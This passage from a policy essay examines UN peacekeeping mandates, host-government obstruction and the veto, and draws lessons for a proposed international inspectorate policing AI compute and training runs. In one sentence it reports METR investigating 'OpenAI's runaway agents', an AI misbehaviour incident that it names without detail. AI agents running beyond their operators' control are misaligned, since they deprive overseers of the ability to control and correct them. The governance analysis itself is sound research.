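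The two studies also group missions differently. Hegre and colleagues count both multidimensional and enforcement missions as ambitious, while Fortna counts multidimensional missions as consent-based. A successful large, expensive mission that runs elections and retrains the police with the government's agreement therefore supports both conclusions. It shows the value of broad tasks and a big budget, but is weak evidence on the value of permission to use force.

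Sierra Leone, which Hegre and colleagues use as an example, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a mandate from other causes. UN peacekeepers arrived in 1999, violence fell sharply, and the war ended three years later. The mission had authority to use force, but it also grew very large, and British troops intervened against the rebels in 2000.

### How often missions use force

The best evidence on how missions use their authority comes from *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014), by the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services, which audits and evaluates the UN's own work. The Office examined eight missions with orders to protect civilians. The Secretary-General's reports from 2010 to 2013 recorded 507 incidents involving attacks on civilians, and missions reported an immediate response to 101 of them, or 20%.

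Both military and political interventions during an attack counted as responses. The mission in Abyei had the highest response rate, 68%. The rate was 26% in the Congo and below 10% in South Sudan and Haiti. The ten deadliest attacks killed more than 2,200 people, and no mission reported responding to any of them while it was happening. Only four missions said they had ever fired a warning shot, and only three had fired with intent to kill.

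In most cases, no peacekeepers were at the scene or reached it before the attack ended. More helicopters might have helped in those cases, but a stronger mandate would not have. Peacekeepers also held back when they were present. In November 2012, the rebel group M23 captured Goma, the main city of North Kivu province, even though UN troops were there. The mission's general mandate to protect civilians allowed it to act alone, but UN leaders argued that it could only support the Congolese army, which had fled.

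The evaluators interviewed people throughout the system and found several reasons for this. Some contributing governments had forbidden their soldiers to take such risks. Commanders thought they were outnumbered and spread too thinly. Missions regarded force as unrealistic when the attackers were government soldiers. Soldiers also feared a court martial or the loss of pay if they were judged to have used too much force. "There are penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction," one interviewee said. The remark became widely used in policy discussions, according to the International Peace Institute's *OIOS Factsheet* (2020).

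The 20% figure is based on missions' own reports, which can be incomplete. It also leaves out attacks that peacekeepers prevented, such as when a patrol frightened off a militia. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services itself considered the deterrent value of the peacekeepers' presence enormous, though impossible to quantify. The UN's peacekeeping department objected that the evaluation overemphasised force and defined it too narrowly, leaving out military work such as escorting civilians to safety. That is a fair objection to judging whole missions by these numbers, but it does not explain why missions so rarely used a power that the Council had given them.

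Missions sometimes threatened force without using it. In December 2011, about 8,000 armed youths destroyed a town in South Sudan and moved towards another, Pibor. The UN mission put armoured vehicles in their way to support the government army. The evaluators describe this as a rare exception.

The problem persisted after the evaluation. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services' *Inspection of the performance of missions’ operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018) notes that a 2017 review again identified the risk of missions failing to respond as a central issue.

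### Why the Council keeps authorising force

The Security Council keeps authorising peacekeeping missions to use force, which is puzzling if they seldom do so. Howard and Dayal (2018), in *In the UN Security Council, Agreement, Not Discord, is the Norm*, point out that the Council has authorised force in every multidimensional mission in a civil war since 1999. For decades before that, most peacekeeping mandates rested on Chapter VI of the UN Charter, which deals with settling disputes peacefully.

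They attribute the change to what they call group preserving. The five permanent members disagree about a lot, but if they could never agree, the Council would lose authority and so would they. They therefore care more about reaching an agreement than about what it contains. Once all five have accepted a wording, none of them wants to reopen the argument over a conflict outside their main interests, so they reuse it for the next mission whether or not it fits.

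The evidence is in Howard and Dayal's longer study, *The Use of Force in UN Peacekeeping* (2017), which combines data on every peacekeeping mandate with dozens of interviews, including some with representatives of all five permanent members of the Security Council. Howard and Dayal rejected three other explanations: that the Council expects force to work, that UN officials copy old texts out of routine, and that the members have come to believe in forceful peacekeeping. They found that no permanent member wanted the UN to develop a real fighting capacity.

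Peacekeepers are poorly suited to fighting. A mission's soldiers come from dozens of countries, have not trained together, use incompatible equipment and may not share a language. Howard and Dayal argue that authorising such a force to fight does harm because it weakens the mission's claim to be impartial, exposes peacekeepers and aid workers to attack, and leads civilians to expect protection they will not get.

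Dorn and Langille (2023) argue in *Use of Force in Peacekeeping* that UN troops have seldom misused force, and that the outrage has been over their failure to use it. Missions have often badly needed a capacity that member states did not supply.

Both pairs of authors agree that UN missions lack the means to fight, but they disagree about whether to provide the means or give up the authority to use force. Statistics cannot easily settle this, because every multidimensional mission in a civil war since 1999 has had that authority, which leaves no recent missions without it for comparison. But missions from those years supply much of the evidence that large UN forces reduce killing. If the authority to use force has damaged their impartiality, the damage has not cancelled out the benefit of having the troops there.

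### The Force Intervention Brigade

After the fall of Goma, the Council adopted Resolution 2098 in early 2013, which created a Force Intervention Brigade within the existing mission in the Congo. Earlier mandates had authorised "all necessary means" to protect civilians, but this one authorised "targeted offensive operations", so the brigade could attack armed groups without waiting for them to attack someone. Its tasks were to stop the groups from expanding, neutralise them and disarm them. South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi provided its 3,069 troops.

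The mission gave M23 a public ultimatum to disarm or face force. The brigade then fought alongside the Congolese army, and M23 gave up in November 2013. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services reported that surrenders by other armed groups also accelerated. It concluded that a clear mandate is the most important factor in whether a mission will use force.

The case only partly supports that conclusion, because the mandate's wording was not the only thing that changed. The three contributing countries had sent their soldiers to a brigade whose stated purpose was to fight. The brigades already in the Congo belonged to the same mission, but some mission staff saw the resolution as a smaller mandate inside a larger one and thought the Council expected the older brigades to use less force than the new one. Some contributing countries insisted on keeping that distinction.

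Zeng tried to measure what the new authority achieved, using the same method as the Africa-wide analysis but only on 130 squares of the eastern Congo. The data ran from the last quarter of 2012 to the third quarter of 2013, when the offensive was under way. Zeng compared the 11 to 13 squares that had peacekeeping bases with others in the same province. The bases stayed in the same places and the extra troops did not fully arrive until the end of the period, so any difference should come mostly from the new authority.

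| Deaths | Estimated change | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All | −22% | −46% to +2% |
| In violence not aimed at civilians | −31% | −64% to +2% |
| In violence aimed at civilians | +23% | −22% to +67% |

The first two estimates are significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. They suggest that the offensive reduced deaths in fighting between armed groups, or between rebels and the army. The third estimate is too uncertain to show whether civilians became safer or less safe. This is disappointing because the mission's main purpose was to protect them, but a study with so few bases and results from only one quarter could easily miss a real improvement.

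M23 had other problems in 2013. The Congolese army's morale had risen, the rebels had lost popular support, and Rwanda and Uganda were giving them less support. Zeng's comparison within provinces removes some of these influences, but not all. If Rwanda's support declined most in places near UN bases, for example, the estimate would include the effect of that decline in the effect of the peacekeepers.

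M23 resurfaced after 2017, and in January 2025 it captured Goma again while UN troops were still in the area. The brigade had removed the group for several years but had not dealt with the reasons people fought or neighbouring states armed them.

Watson and colleagues describe the brigade as the example that supporters of UN peace enforcement cite most often. They still advise the UN to keep peacekeeping and enforcement clearly separate. They argue that forceful operations in Afghanistan, the Sahel and Somalia often made matters worse by increasing abuses and protecting governments that endangered civilians. Much of this evidence comes from counter-terrorism campaigns that the UN did not run, so it is only indirect evidence of what another UN brigade would do, but it does suggest that the 2013 case was unusually favourable.

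### Too many tasks

Another problem is that tasks added to a mandate can grow in scope and stay in place for years. Orders to protect civilians were first aimed at the threat of attack by armed groups, but the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services found that they had come to cover crime, feuds between communities and land disputes. By 2014, such orders had been in use for up to 13 years, and the Security Council had never withdrawn them from an active mission.

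Blair and colleagues studied how missions in Africa carried out their mandates between 1998 and 2016. Missions with more fragmented mandates tended to carry out less of them, especially peacebuilding tasks such as reforming institutions. Missions also tended to do less peacebuilding where violence continued, but not less security work. The researchers think security work didn't fall because rebel violence and government violence have opposite effects on it that cancel out, since missions are better equipped to respond to rebels.

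A mission can complete a smaller share of a longer list of tasks and still do more in total. Suppose it completes 8 of 10 tasks under one mandate and 10 of 20 under another. It achieves more under the second mandate, which fits the good results Hegre and colleagues found for ambitious missions. But it also leaves ten tasks undone instead of two, and those ten may be the most important.

António Guterres's review of UN peace operations, dated 22 July 2026, proposes giving missions fewer tasks. The Institute for Security Studies' *UN Peace Operations Review May Struggle to Deliver for Africa* (2026) reports that the review contains 15 priorities and 47 recommendations. The review calls for mandates that concentrate on the political and security tasks the UN does best, with deadlines, a clear end state and enough resources. Missions would be lighter and more mobile, and the Security Council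 would adapt their mandates as conditions changed. UN peacekeepers would still not carry out peace enforcement or counter-terrorism.

This does not necessarily conflict with the simulations that favoured ambitious missions, which assumed that the budget would double. Guterres was writing for a UN that has just cut peacekeeping by nearly half a billion dollars. With less money, it makes sense to cut tasks from mandates before missions drop them haphazardly. The deadlines are harder to reconcile with Zeng's finding that peacekeepers' protection did not reliably last after they left, because a mandate with a fixed end date could expire while the danger remains.

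Critics say the review is less ambitious than the situation requires and avoids accountability. The Institute for Security Studies adds that the review does not settle who should carry out enforcement if UN peacekeepers will not, and that it includes too little on how African organisations could work with coalitions of neighbouring states. The review has no mechanism for following up its recommendations, and Guterres's successor may have other priorities. A high-level panel's 2015 proposals on peace operations won much praise, but UN members carried out only some of them.

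### Which powers would an AI inspectorate use?

The record of peacekeeping suggests that before the designers of an AI inspectorate write a power into its treaty, they should ask whether its staff and member states would use it. The ranking below is an inference from that record and is untested, since no AI inspectorate exists.

| Power | Who would have to act | Likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Report what inspectors find | Inspectors and their director | Routine |
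| Inspect on request, at a time agreed with the host | Inspectors and the host | Frequent |
| Inspect without notice | The director or a board, then the host at the gate | Occasional, unless the treaty sets a schedule |
| Order a halt to a training run | A board of member states | Rare |
| Compel a halt by force or sabotage | Governments with the means to do it | Almost never against a strong state |

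Powers further down the table require more people to agree before they are used, and those people risk more if they are wrong. Reporting an unexplained gap in a data centre's records is routine for an inspector. But a board that halts a training run over such a gap might cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, and its members will have to explain themselves if the gap turns out to be a clerical error. If they do nothing and the run was legal, nobody will notice. They would face the same lopsided penalties as the soldiers in the 2014 evaluation.

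Missions can also fail to report disobedience. The evaluators found no case in which a mission had told the Security Council that a unit had refused an order, and officers reportedly preferred to stay on good terms with the units. An AI inspectorate's director might be just as reluctant to embarrass a government that pays a quarter of the budget. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring inspectors to send their findings to all members at the same time.

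How often a power is used affects how well it deters. In the game of temptation, a government complied when qF ≥ 1, where q was the chance of detection and F the penalty. That assumed that a penalty always followed detection. If it follows only with probability u, the condition becomes

q × u × F ≥ 1.

A mild penalty that governments will reliably impose can deter violations better than a harsh one that they usually avoid. Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that inspectors catch half of all violations. If member states impose a severe penalty of 5 in 20% of those cases, the rate at which missions reported responding to attacks, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.5, which is too little to deter violations. If they impose a penalty half as large 90% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2.5, or about 1.1, which is enough.

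The inspectorate would therefore be better off with powers that take effect by default. The draft coalition treaty's 30-day rule has the wrong default, because an overworked or timid agency would approve training runs by doing nothing. If permission instead expired unless inspectors renewed it, the same inaction would stop the run. Developers would reasonably object that a slow agency could then hold up legal work for months, so the rule would need a quick appeal process and might apply only to the largest runs.

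Surprise inspections could become routine in a similar way. If a board has to vote on each one, every visit is an accusation, and members may hesitate to accuse an ally. A treaty could avoid this by requiring inspectors to visit a certain number of randomly chosen sites each month. The Congo brigade's experience also suggests that specific instructions help. "Inspectors shall visit within three days if 5% of a site's computing time is unexplained" leaves less room for hesitation than "inspectors may take all necessary measures".

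Matanock's results suggest making benefits depend on compliance, which is another option between ordering a halt and using force. Members could buy new chips only while they held a current certificate from the inspectorate. Somebody would still have to decide to withhold a certificate, but enforcing that decision would not require entering a data centre against the host's wishes. Withholding certificates would have less effect on a country that makes its own chips.

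One argument for keeping the strongest powers in the treaty, even if nobody expects to use them, is that a government cannot be certain that a threat is empty. In peacekeeping, armoured vehicles can deter an attack without firing. But even unused powers have drawbacks. A state may refuse to join a treaty that lets others compel it, and other governments may cut back their own monitoring because they believe the inspectorate will act. Howard and Dayal describe similar false expectations among civilians who live near a UN base.

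The number of tasks given to the inspectorate matters too. Governments would be tempted to add cybersecurity, election interference, job losses and biased algorithms to its mandate, because it would be the only international body with access to data centres. Each might deserve attention, but if AI inspectors behaved like UN missions, they would complete a smaller share of a longer list. Counting chips and accounting for their computing time is already a large job, and inspectors can check the result, which they could not do for most of the additions.

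## What happens when a host government stops cooperating?

When a host government orders a UN mission to leave, the mission leaves. Most governments that tire of a mission find it easier to let it stay but hold up its visas, block its patrols and ground its helicopters until it can see and do very little. AI inspectors would face both expulsion and obstruction. Obstruction might be worse, because a government could keep inspectors away from the sites that matter and still point to their presence as a sign of good faith.

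### Three levels of consent

*Host-Country Consent in UN Peacekeeping* (Gregory and Sharland, 2023), a Stimson Center study, uses "consent" for three things: permission for a mission to deploy, willingness to let it carry out its mandate, and acceptance by the population. The study draws on 63 interviews and concentrates on six missions. More than half of the interviewees worked for those missions and only two represented non-state parties to a conflict, so the study mostly describes obstruction as UN staff experience it.

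A government often agrees to a deployment in a hurry, while a war still threatens it, and may pay little attention to the mandate. The Security Council then revises the mandate at each renewal, and after some years the government can end up hosting a mission whose tasks it never accepted. In 2022 Mali told the Council that it would not carry out the human rights provisions in the new mandate or support full freedom of movement for the mission. An AI treaty could face this problem sooner, because states would have to revise a compute cap regularly. A government that had admitted inspectors under a limit of 10²⁶ operations might see a cut to 10²⁵ as a different agreement.

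Daily cooperation depends on many people besides the country's leaders. Even if the president supports the mission, an officer at a checkpoint may demand a bribe. Some delays in South Sudan and Abyei arose because officers had never heard of the UN's immunities or had no working phone to call a superior.

Local people's view of a mission matters because politicians respond to it. Mass protests against the UN mission in the eastern Congo in 2022 led the government to reconsider the timetable for the mission's departure. In Abyei, which has no functioning police service, UN police trained local volunteers to help keep order. In June 2022 the scheme spread to northern Abyei, which the mission had previously been unable to enter.

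### Obstruction without expulsion

In early 2020 South Sudan's army began asking the UN mission to give notice of its planned movements. The stated purpose was to keep the army informed, but soldiers turned back any patrol or flight that lacked a stamped acknowledgement, so the mission effectively needed the army's permission to move. One peacekeeper told Gregory and Sharland that "we have become slaves" to the notices.

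A host government can block selected parts of a mandate by withholding visas. Sudan withheld them from three police units and 107 individual officers bound for Abyei, which prevented the mission from doing much of its law and order work. Sudan also appeared unwilling to admit human rights officers, although the Council had repeatedly called for human rights monitoring there. Governments also raise money from missions. In June 2022, South Sudan announced a $250 permit for each cargo the mission imported.

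Peacekeepers have died after authorities restricted UN flights. In September 2021 local authorities repeatedly refused to let the UN mission in Abyei evacuate a sick or injured peacekeeper by air, and the peacekeeper died. The Central African Republic banned the UN from flying at night. In October 2022 the ban delayed the evacuation of a patrol that had hit an explosive device, contributing to the deaths of three Bangladeshi soldiers. Several Security Council members denounced the ban, and the government lifted it for medical flights in early 2023.

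Morocco does not let the UN mission in Western Sahara meet civic groups or local officials in the part of the territory it controls. On the Moroccan side, the mission deals only with the army and a single government representative. The UN created the mission to organise a referendum on Western Sahara's future, and it can hardly do that without speaking to the people who live there.

Counting refusals can understate how much a host government obstructs a mission, because staff stop asking to go where they expect soldiers to turn them back. Suppose a mission plans 100 patrols and the army blocks 40. If commanders drop those 40 from the next month's plan, the refusal rate falls from 40% to zero, even though the same 60 patrols go out. An AI inspectorate could avoid this error by choosing sites at random and publishing the share it visited, counting every missed site regardless of the reason.

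Host governments often obstruct a peacekeeping mission as an alternative to expelling it, because missions bring money and some security and can freeze a dispute the government is in no hurry to settle. Sudan and South Sudan, for example, both rejected proposals to give the Abyei mission political staff, so they kept the calm it provided and put off deciding who owned the area. The UN stays under bad conditions because withdrawing would leave civilians unprotected.

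A host government could defeat an AI inspectorate through delay alone. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 96 days on 30,000 chips, so a government that held up the inspectors' visas for that long could hide an entire forbidden run without refusing an inspection.

### Egypt, Eritrea and Mali

In May 1967 the UN Emergency Force had about 3,400 troops on Egypt's side of the border with Israel. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was under pressure to support Syria against Israel, and rival Arab governments taunted him for hiding behind the UN. On 16 May Egypt asked the force to pull back from the border. Nasser may have wanted only a partial withdrawal. But the Secretary-General, U Thant, replied that the force could not stand aside so that the two armies could face each other, and that if it withdrew at all, it would have to withdraw completely. Two days later Egypt asked the whole force to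 leave, and U Thant agreed.

U Thant had little choice but to withdraw the peacekeepers. The General Assembly had created the force and had no power to impose it on Egypt, and India and Yugoslavia, two of the main contributors, were ready to take their soldiers home. U Thant asked Israel to accept the peacekeepers on its side of the line, but Israel refused, as it always had. Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. The Security Council met but adopted no resolution before war broke out on 5 June, when some peacekeepers had still not left.

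Eritrea got rid of its mission more slowly. After a war with Ethiopia from 1998 to 2000, the two governments agreed to accept a commission's ruling on their border as final. UN peacekeepers patrolled a buffer zone inside Eritrea in the meantime. In 2002 the commission awarded Eritrea the town of Badme, where the war had started, and Ethiopia refused to hand it over. Eritrea wanted the Security Council to make Ethiopia comply. The Council urged Ethiopia to accept the ruling but did not punish it for refusing.

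Eritrea then put pressure on the peacekeepers. In October 2005 it banned UN helicopters from its airspace. When the UN Security Council demanded that it lift the ban and threatened sanctions, Eritrea expelled the mission's North American, European and Russian staff. In December 2007 it cut off the mission's fuel. The troops had to leave the buffer zone early in 2008, and the Council closed the mission that July. Full-scale war did not follow, but the Eritrean and Ethiopian armies faced each other across the border until their governments made peace in 2018.

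Eritrea's quarrel was more with the UN Security Council and Ethiopia than with the peacekeepers, but the peacekeepers were easier to act against. AI inspectors could become targets for the same reason. If a treaty promised a country access to chips and the chips never came, or if a rival broke the rules and went unpunished, the country's easiest protest would be to shut out the inspectors.

Mali's government wanted a partner that would fight. The UN mission, MINUSMA, had arrived in 2013 to help restore state authority in the north. It also supported a 2015 peace agreement that effectively froze the conflict and left the government with little prospect of regaining control there. The officers who took power in coups in 2020 and 2021 wanted the north back, and they disliked the mission's human rights reports, which often implicated Malian soldiers. In 2021 they invited in the Wagner Group,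 a Russian mercenary company whose fighters joined the army's attacks.

On 16 June 2023 Mali's foreign minister told the Security Council that the UN mission had become "part of the problem" and must leave at once. The mission had a Chapter VII mandate, but Gregory and Sharland recount that even its strongest supporters on the Council felt forced to agree, and the mandate ended two weeks later. Later that year Malian and Wagner forces took Kidal, a northern town that separatists had held for a decade, and in January 2024 the junta formally ended the peace agreement. The junta did not gain lasting security. In September 2025 jihadists began attacking fuel convoys bound for the capital, and the shortages closed schools across the country for two weeks. The mission might not have prevented this had it stayed, since it never had a mandate for counter-terrorism.

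Mali's government was able to expel its UN mission because it had found a substitute in Wagner, Eugene Chen argues in the opening chapter of *Understanding the interlocking shifts, actors and institutions contributing to peace and security* (Chen, Adhikari and colleagues). Chen argues that host governments valued UN missions for helping to protect them from rebels, and no longer needed them once someone else offered protection without human rights reports. The Central African Republic also hired Wagner but kept its UN mission, apparently because its security problems were too great for any one partner. The Congo invited in an East African force in 2022, but that force failed to contain the M23 rebels. In 2023 the government turned to a southern African force to replace it, and late that year asked the UN to withdraw faster. The southern African force struggled too, and in 2024 the government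 slowed the UN withdrawal.

Three countries are too few to establish the theory, and it is easy to decide in hindsight that Wagner competed with the UN in one place and complemented it in another. The Congo is the most persuasive case, because the government changed its mind about the UN after the second substitute also disappointed it. If Chen is right, being hard to replace will do more to preserve consent than communicating courteously. An AI inspectorate that controlled access to chips would be hard to replace in a country that had to import them, but a country that made its own would need some other reason to keep the inspectors.

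### South Sudan since 2021

South Sudan has obstructed the UN peacekeeping mission there for years without expelling it. Between 2017 and 2021, the mission faced more than 715 restrictions on its movement. In July 2021, at the government's suggestion, senior officials from both sides began meeting monthly about customs, visas and patrols. A mission official told Gregory and Sharland that the army had been turning back about 45% of uniformed patrols, but only 4–5% by August 2022. Part of this drop may have come from the mission no longer attempting some patrols, but other violations declined too. Restrictions rose again in the first half of 2023.

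The situation had worsened by early 2026, as South Sudan slid back towards civil war. The government reportedly ordered the mission to evacuate its staff from three counties in Jonglei State before an offensive against opposition forces there, according to Security Council Report's *March 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The order would have removed the people protecting civilians, who were also the most credible witnesses to what the army did.

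On 10 February the United States, which drafts the Council's resolutions on South Sudan, warned that "any further non-cooperation" would threaten the mission's viability. Other members were more cautious. A threat to withdraw peacekeepers gives a government little reason to cooperate if it wants fewer of them in its way. The Council did not close the mission, and the government did not expel it. Peacekeepers were still working in South Sudan in late August, when the President of the General Assembly told a United Nations meeting that two of them had died there in the line of duty days before.

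### Why Chapter VII does not replace consent

The Security Council could legally use Chapter VII to order a state to accept a mission, but the order would be hard to enforce in practice. Peacekeepers need the host's ports, roads, airfields and fuel. Governments lend soldiers on the understanding that the host has invited them, and few would leave them in a country whose army had become hostile. To stay without the host's consent, a force would have to be able to defeat that army.

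In 2006, Sudan blocked a peacekeeping force that the UN Security Council had the legal authority to send. The Council had authorised up to 17,300 UN troops for Darfur, partly under Chapter VII, and invited Sudan's consent. Sudan refused, and the force never deployed. Peacekeepers arrived only after Sudan accepted a joint mission of the UN and the African Union the following year, after long negotiations over its composition.

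The political meaning of Chapter VII has also changed. Chapter VII originally allowed the Council to act without a government's agreement. Chen and colleagues describe how, in the past two decades, its use has increasingly signalled that the government wants a mission that will use force against its enemies. A Chapter VII mandate may therefore make a mission more dependent on its host, because the two are fighting on the same side.

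A Chapter VII resolution could likewise oblige states to admit AI inspectors to their data centres, but it could not make the visits useful. Inspectors need the operator's engineers to explain how jobs are scheduled, provide the logs and decrypt stored data. Soldiers can take control of a crossroads by force, but inspectors who forced their way into a data centre might still be unable to access what is on its machines.

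### What might keep a host cooperating

Gregory and Sharland want the Council to sign a memorandum of understanding with the main parties before it authorises a mission. The memorandum would state the mission's purpose, its likely duration and the tasks that the Council might add later, and might include a clause ending the mission after five or ten years. The UN could use the negotiations to test whether a government meant to cooperate, and could still decide not to send a mission. A memorandum would offer less protection against a change of government. If Mali's leaders had signed one in 2013, two coups would have taken place by the time the junta expelled the mission ten years later.

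Regular reporting is easier, and there is some evidence that it works. One mission official said that violations fell after the government saw that a complaint to the Security Council would hurt it more than settling the matter locally. But the Council required only seven of the twelve missions then operating to report on violations regularly, and they used different terms and counted different things. Some staff said that serious obstruction had appeared in the Secretary-General's reports only years after it began, or once it was over. If publication is optional, each report looks like a political attack on the host. An AI inspectorate could publish a list of every refused or delayed visit on a fixed date, in the same form for all countries, so that no official would have to decide whether to accuse a government.

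Pressure from other governments works best when it is specific and comes early. When the Lebanese army blocked UN helicopter flights in 2021, the head of UN peacekeeping raised this with ambassadors and soon resolved it. In South Sudan, the head of mission meets African and Western diplomats every month to agree on common messages. Neighbours can apply pressure that the UN cannot, since they control trade routes and borders, but they may also have their own interests in the conflict, as Rwanda does in the Congo. The Security Council often undercuts such pressure. China and Russia abstained on Mali's mandate in 2022, calling its human rights provisions excessive and intrusive, and Mali then announced that it would not carry them out.

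The Council finds it easier to unite against violence than against bureaucratic obstruction. Divisions hampered its other work in the first half of 2026, but in June it adopted a resolution on accountability for crimes against peacekeepers, which Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) calls important. Such a resolution does not help a mission that is obstructed only by visa delays.

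Guterres's 2026 review of peace operations proposes formal agreements among the Council, the UN Secretariat and the host state that would define the mission's purpose and each side's responsibilities. The Challenges Forum (2025), a network that works on peace operations, reports that experts at meetings in New York in November 2025 favoured a similar compact, partly because it could make pulling out politically harder.

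The Institute for Security Studies reports that critics object that such agreements put the host's interests first. The objection has force because a government could cite the agreement against any task it did not mention, including one that the Council added after a massacre. In return, the UN would get a promise of cooperation, which it already has in the status-of-forces agreement. Whether the new agreement would add anything depends on what happened when the host broke it. Chen (2026) points out in *A Start, Not an End* that the review also sets no timetable. The next Secretary-General will therefore decide whether anyone drafts these agreements.

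States negotiating an AI treaty would have more time to settle terms with hosts than peacekeeping missions often do, because inspectors do not have to deploy in the middle of a war. They could agree in advance on how quickly a host must issue visas, which officials may refuse entry and on what grounds, and what follows a refusal. The agreement would favour hosts less if a later, stricter limit took effect automatically unless a large majority of members voted it down.

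### Inspectors inside AI companies

In most countries, AI inspectors would need consent from companies as well as the government. The UN mission in Lebanon has faced a similar problem. When it tried to visit suspicious sites near the border, the Lebanese army often cited the need to respect private property, which a mission official called "one of the nightmares for us". Most large AI data centres are also private property, so a government that had signed a treaty could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had no legal power to open one to inspectors.

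Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states passed national laws to deal with site owners who refuse to admit international inspectors. In the United States, if the owner of a chemical plant refuses, the government has to seek a search warrant. An AI treaty would need members to pass similar laws before inspections began, with deadlines short enough that any court case would end before the training run did.

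So far, the closest thing to resident AI inspectors is outside evaluators whose access depends on the company's permission. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated OpenAI's runaway agents, similar access to its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with four organisations that study or test AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

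These evaluators can see more than most peacekeepers in a hostile country. An evaluator who works beside the engineers can ask why a test failed and read the discussion about it. Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but bank examiners have legal authority to be there and the bank cannot ask them to leave, while the AI evaluators depend on an agreement with the company they assess.

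Companies have good reasons to want the rights to redact reports and to ask for delays, since a report might reveal a trade secret or a security flaw that an attacker could exploit. But companies can also use these rights to weaken a damaging finding, and a reader cannot tell from a blacked-out line why the text was removed. An evaluator can refuse a request for delay, but it may find that hard if it hopes to keep working inside the company, and a warning published after a model's release comes too late to affect the decision to release it. METR has agreements with both companies, so a quarrel with one might also make it worry about its standing with the other.

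UN missions commonly send a human rights report to the host government about a week before publishing it. The government can attach a reply but does not edit the findings. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule, with redactions only for real secrets. An outside arbiter could decide what counts as a secret, and the evaluators could publish the number of redactions and the reason for each. The agreement could cap any delay in publication at, say, 14 days.

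The agreed scope matters as much as the right to publish. Morocco has kept the UN in Western Sahara for decades by reading the mandate narrowly. A company could likewise give evaluators full access to its finished models and none to a large training run under way at the same time, and both sides could honestly say the agreement was working. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are only weeks old, and it is not yet clear what would happen if an evaluator's finding threatened to delay a valuable product. A national government could also intervene, for instance by classifying the work and barring outsiders from it.

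### Access that could outlast a quarrel

Some sources of information need continuing permission, while others keep working until someone stops them. The comparison below is an inference from the peacekeeping cases and the verification methods described earlier.

| Source of information | Who can cut it off | What outsiders would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and interviews | The host or the company, at once | Notes already sent abroad |
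| Sensors in a data centre | Whoever controls the power and network there | Readings up to the moment they stopped |
| Records of chip sales | The governments of the countries that make the chips | A count of what the host has bought |
| Satellite images | Nobody on the ground, though a host can disguise a site | A view of large buildings and cooling plant |
| Chip permits that lapse unless renewed | Anyone who can defeat the device | Chips that stop or slow down when the permit lapses |

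A determined government could stop the sensors from working, just as North Korea and Iran shut out nuclear inspectors, but it would have to do something visible. When a sensor stops transmitting, every other member knows when and where it happened and can ask why, whereas a patrol that never sets out leaves no trace. This works only if the sensors send their readings out of the country continuously. If the host stores the readings, it can withhold old ones as well as block new ones.

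Power and network failures can also interrupt a site's reporting, so the treaty would have to specify how long a gap in reporting can last before it counts as a refusal. That depends on how many operations the treaty allows in a single run. In a week, a site with 30,000 chips could perform about 7% of the operations needed to exceed a cap of 10²⁶, so inspectors would have time to wait for an explanation. If the cap were 10²⁴, the same site could exceed it in 23 hours.

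Refusing an inspection also has to cost enough. Suppose a government has broken the limit, an inspection would expose it with probability q, and the penalty for being caught is F. By admitting the inspectors it expects to lose qF. If it refuses, it loses R, the penalty for refusal. It will choose whichever costs less, so its expected loss is

the smaller of R and qF.

If q = 0.8 and F = 5, a cheating government that lets inspectors in loses 4 on average. If the penalty for refusing is only 0.5, it will refuse, and raising F to 50 changes nothing. In the game of temptation, where cheating gained a government 1, it would cheat and refuse inspection, for a net gain of 0.5. A large penalty for cheating therefore fails to deter a government that faces only a small penalty for refusing inspection. Treaty negotiators may be tempted to accept this combination because harsh penalties for cheating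 sound firm and mild ones for refusal sound respectful of sovereignty.

Even an honest government may have reasons to refuse inspectors, such as military work in the same building. A heavy penalty for refusing would press it to find a compromise, perhaps by letting inspectors check power use and chip counts without seeing the screens. The penalty should begin automatically, without a vote. New chip deliveries could stop on the tenth day after a refusal and resume on the day inspectors got in. Between two rivals, if one side closed a site to inspectors, the other could close a comparable one.

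The treaty would need to limit how far governments can close sites in response to each other's closures. Each closure would leave both governments knowing less, and a government that can no longer see what its rival is doing may break the agreement out of fear. The treaty could let each side close a few sites in turn, but treat switching off a core set of sensors at the largest data centres as a separate and more serious breach, even in retaliation.

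## Who can punish a powerful state that breaks the rules?

If the United States or China broke an AI agreement, only the other country or a large group of trading partners could punish it severely. The two countries lead the world in AI, and each can veto action by the UN Security Council. Even weaker states, such as North Korea and Iran, have gone unpunished for years after inspectors reported them. But rivals have sometimes kept to arms treaties that nobody else could enforce, because both sides gained from them.

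### How the veto works

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, any permanent member can block a Security Council decision by voting against it, unless the decision is procedural. Abstaining does not count as a veto. When the Council votes on how to settle a dispute peacefully, a state involved in the dispute has to abstain. The Charter has no such rule for sanctions or force under Chapter VII, so the United States could vote on sanctions against itself.

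In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to call for compliance with the judgment, but the United States vetoed the resolution.

Permanent members of the Security Council also protect their allies. In 2021 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended Syria's privileges for violating the ban on chemical weapons. Russia backed Syria, and tougher measures stalled in the Security Council (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). The OPCW could act because no state has a veto there, but it could only withdraw privileges it had granted.

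After a veto, the General Assembly can still condemn a state and recommend sanctions, but it cannot oblige anyone to impose them. Since 2022 it has met automatically whenever a permanent member casts a veto, and the member is expected to defend its vote in public.

### How one country ended the UN force in Lebanon

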